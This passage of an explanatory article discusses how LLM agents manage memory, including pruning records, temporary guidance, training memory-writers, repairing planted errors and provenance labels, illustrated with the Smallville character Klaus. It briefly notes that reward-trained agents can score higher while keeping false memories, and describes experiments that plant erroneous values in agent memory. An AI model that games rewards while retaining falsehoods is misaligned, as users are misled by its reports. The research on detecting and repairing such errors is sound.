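| Rarely recalled | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Bad results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Either | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

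Deleting records that led to bad results helped all three agents when the right answers were available to judge those results. It also removed some examples that looked relevant but gave little guidance. When a model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's score by more than seven points, presumably because the judge's mistakes led the software to delete good records.

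Deleting rarely recalled records doesn't require a judge, and it shrank EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its accuracy. But it wouldn't help Klaus, because the software keeps recalling his false memories. It would instead delete the sentence about his moving to the town for college, because the search missed it.

Temporary guidance requires raw logs and a record of which past tasks succeeded. Writing the guidance takes an extra call to the model each time, but agents sometimes finished sooner with it. They averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for agents with raw logs. Because the guidance is temporary, agents also can't reuse rules that have proved reliable, although keeping such rules doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules before storing them, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for agents that relied on condensed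 memory. Adding the screened rules to temporary guidance lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

If Smallville's software discarded reflections after use, Klaus would lose Friday's conclusion about his childhood. The two conversations it was based on would remain, so the model could draw the same conclusion again the next week.

Designers can also train a model to write better memories. This adds no compute when the agent runs, but it requires many example tasks with good memories. Choi and colleagues trained a small model on such examples and tried several additional training goals. The most effective was predicting a reward related to the model's progress on the task. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, adding this goal raised the average score from 45.2 to 49.0. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.5 with the added goal and 42.1 without it. Training the model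 to match the meaning of the example memories more closely lowered the score to 40.9 before reinforcement learning.

They didn't measure whether any of this training made false claims disappear sooner. Higher scores don't show that it did, because a model can do better at its tasks while keeping errors that those tasks don't expose. It could also get rid of errors by forgetting nearly everything. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) raises a similar concern about Memory-R1 and systems like it, since rewards for correct final answers don't directly require the stored memories to be true.

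An agent can also try to repair its memory after a mistake. Xiao and colleagues planted an error and restored a clean copy of the memory three rounds later, which removed 70% of the error's remaining effect. Restoring only the conversation removed 28%, and restoring both removed 98%. For Klaus, restoring both would mean correcting his memory stream and what Maria believes. But the researchers had a clean copy because they had planted the error themselves.

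Without such a copy, the agent has to find the error on its own. Jiang and colleagues built a system that checks every answer by tracing the facts behind it back through memory, and can reread the original conversation to repair a faulty record. On one set of 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but changed 44 of 1,244 right answers to wrong ones, and it needed extra model calls for every question. In a separate test, planted wrong values had led to wrong answers. When the model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no error about two thirds of the time. If every record contains the same false value, checking the answer against memory confirms that value.

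Labelling each memory with its source doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording where every memory came from, who wrote it and what evidence supports it, and keeping observations separate from inferences. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a system called MEMIR that does much of this. It answered questions about long conversations better than existing memory systems, but used more computation whenever it stored something.

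Such labels would show that Monday's answer, Wednesday's story and Friday's reflection are all based on Klaus's own words, while the sentence about his move came from the people who created him. The software could then give that sentence priority when the two accounts conflict, if the search finds it.
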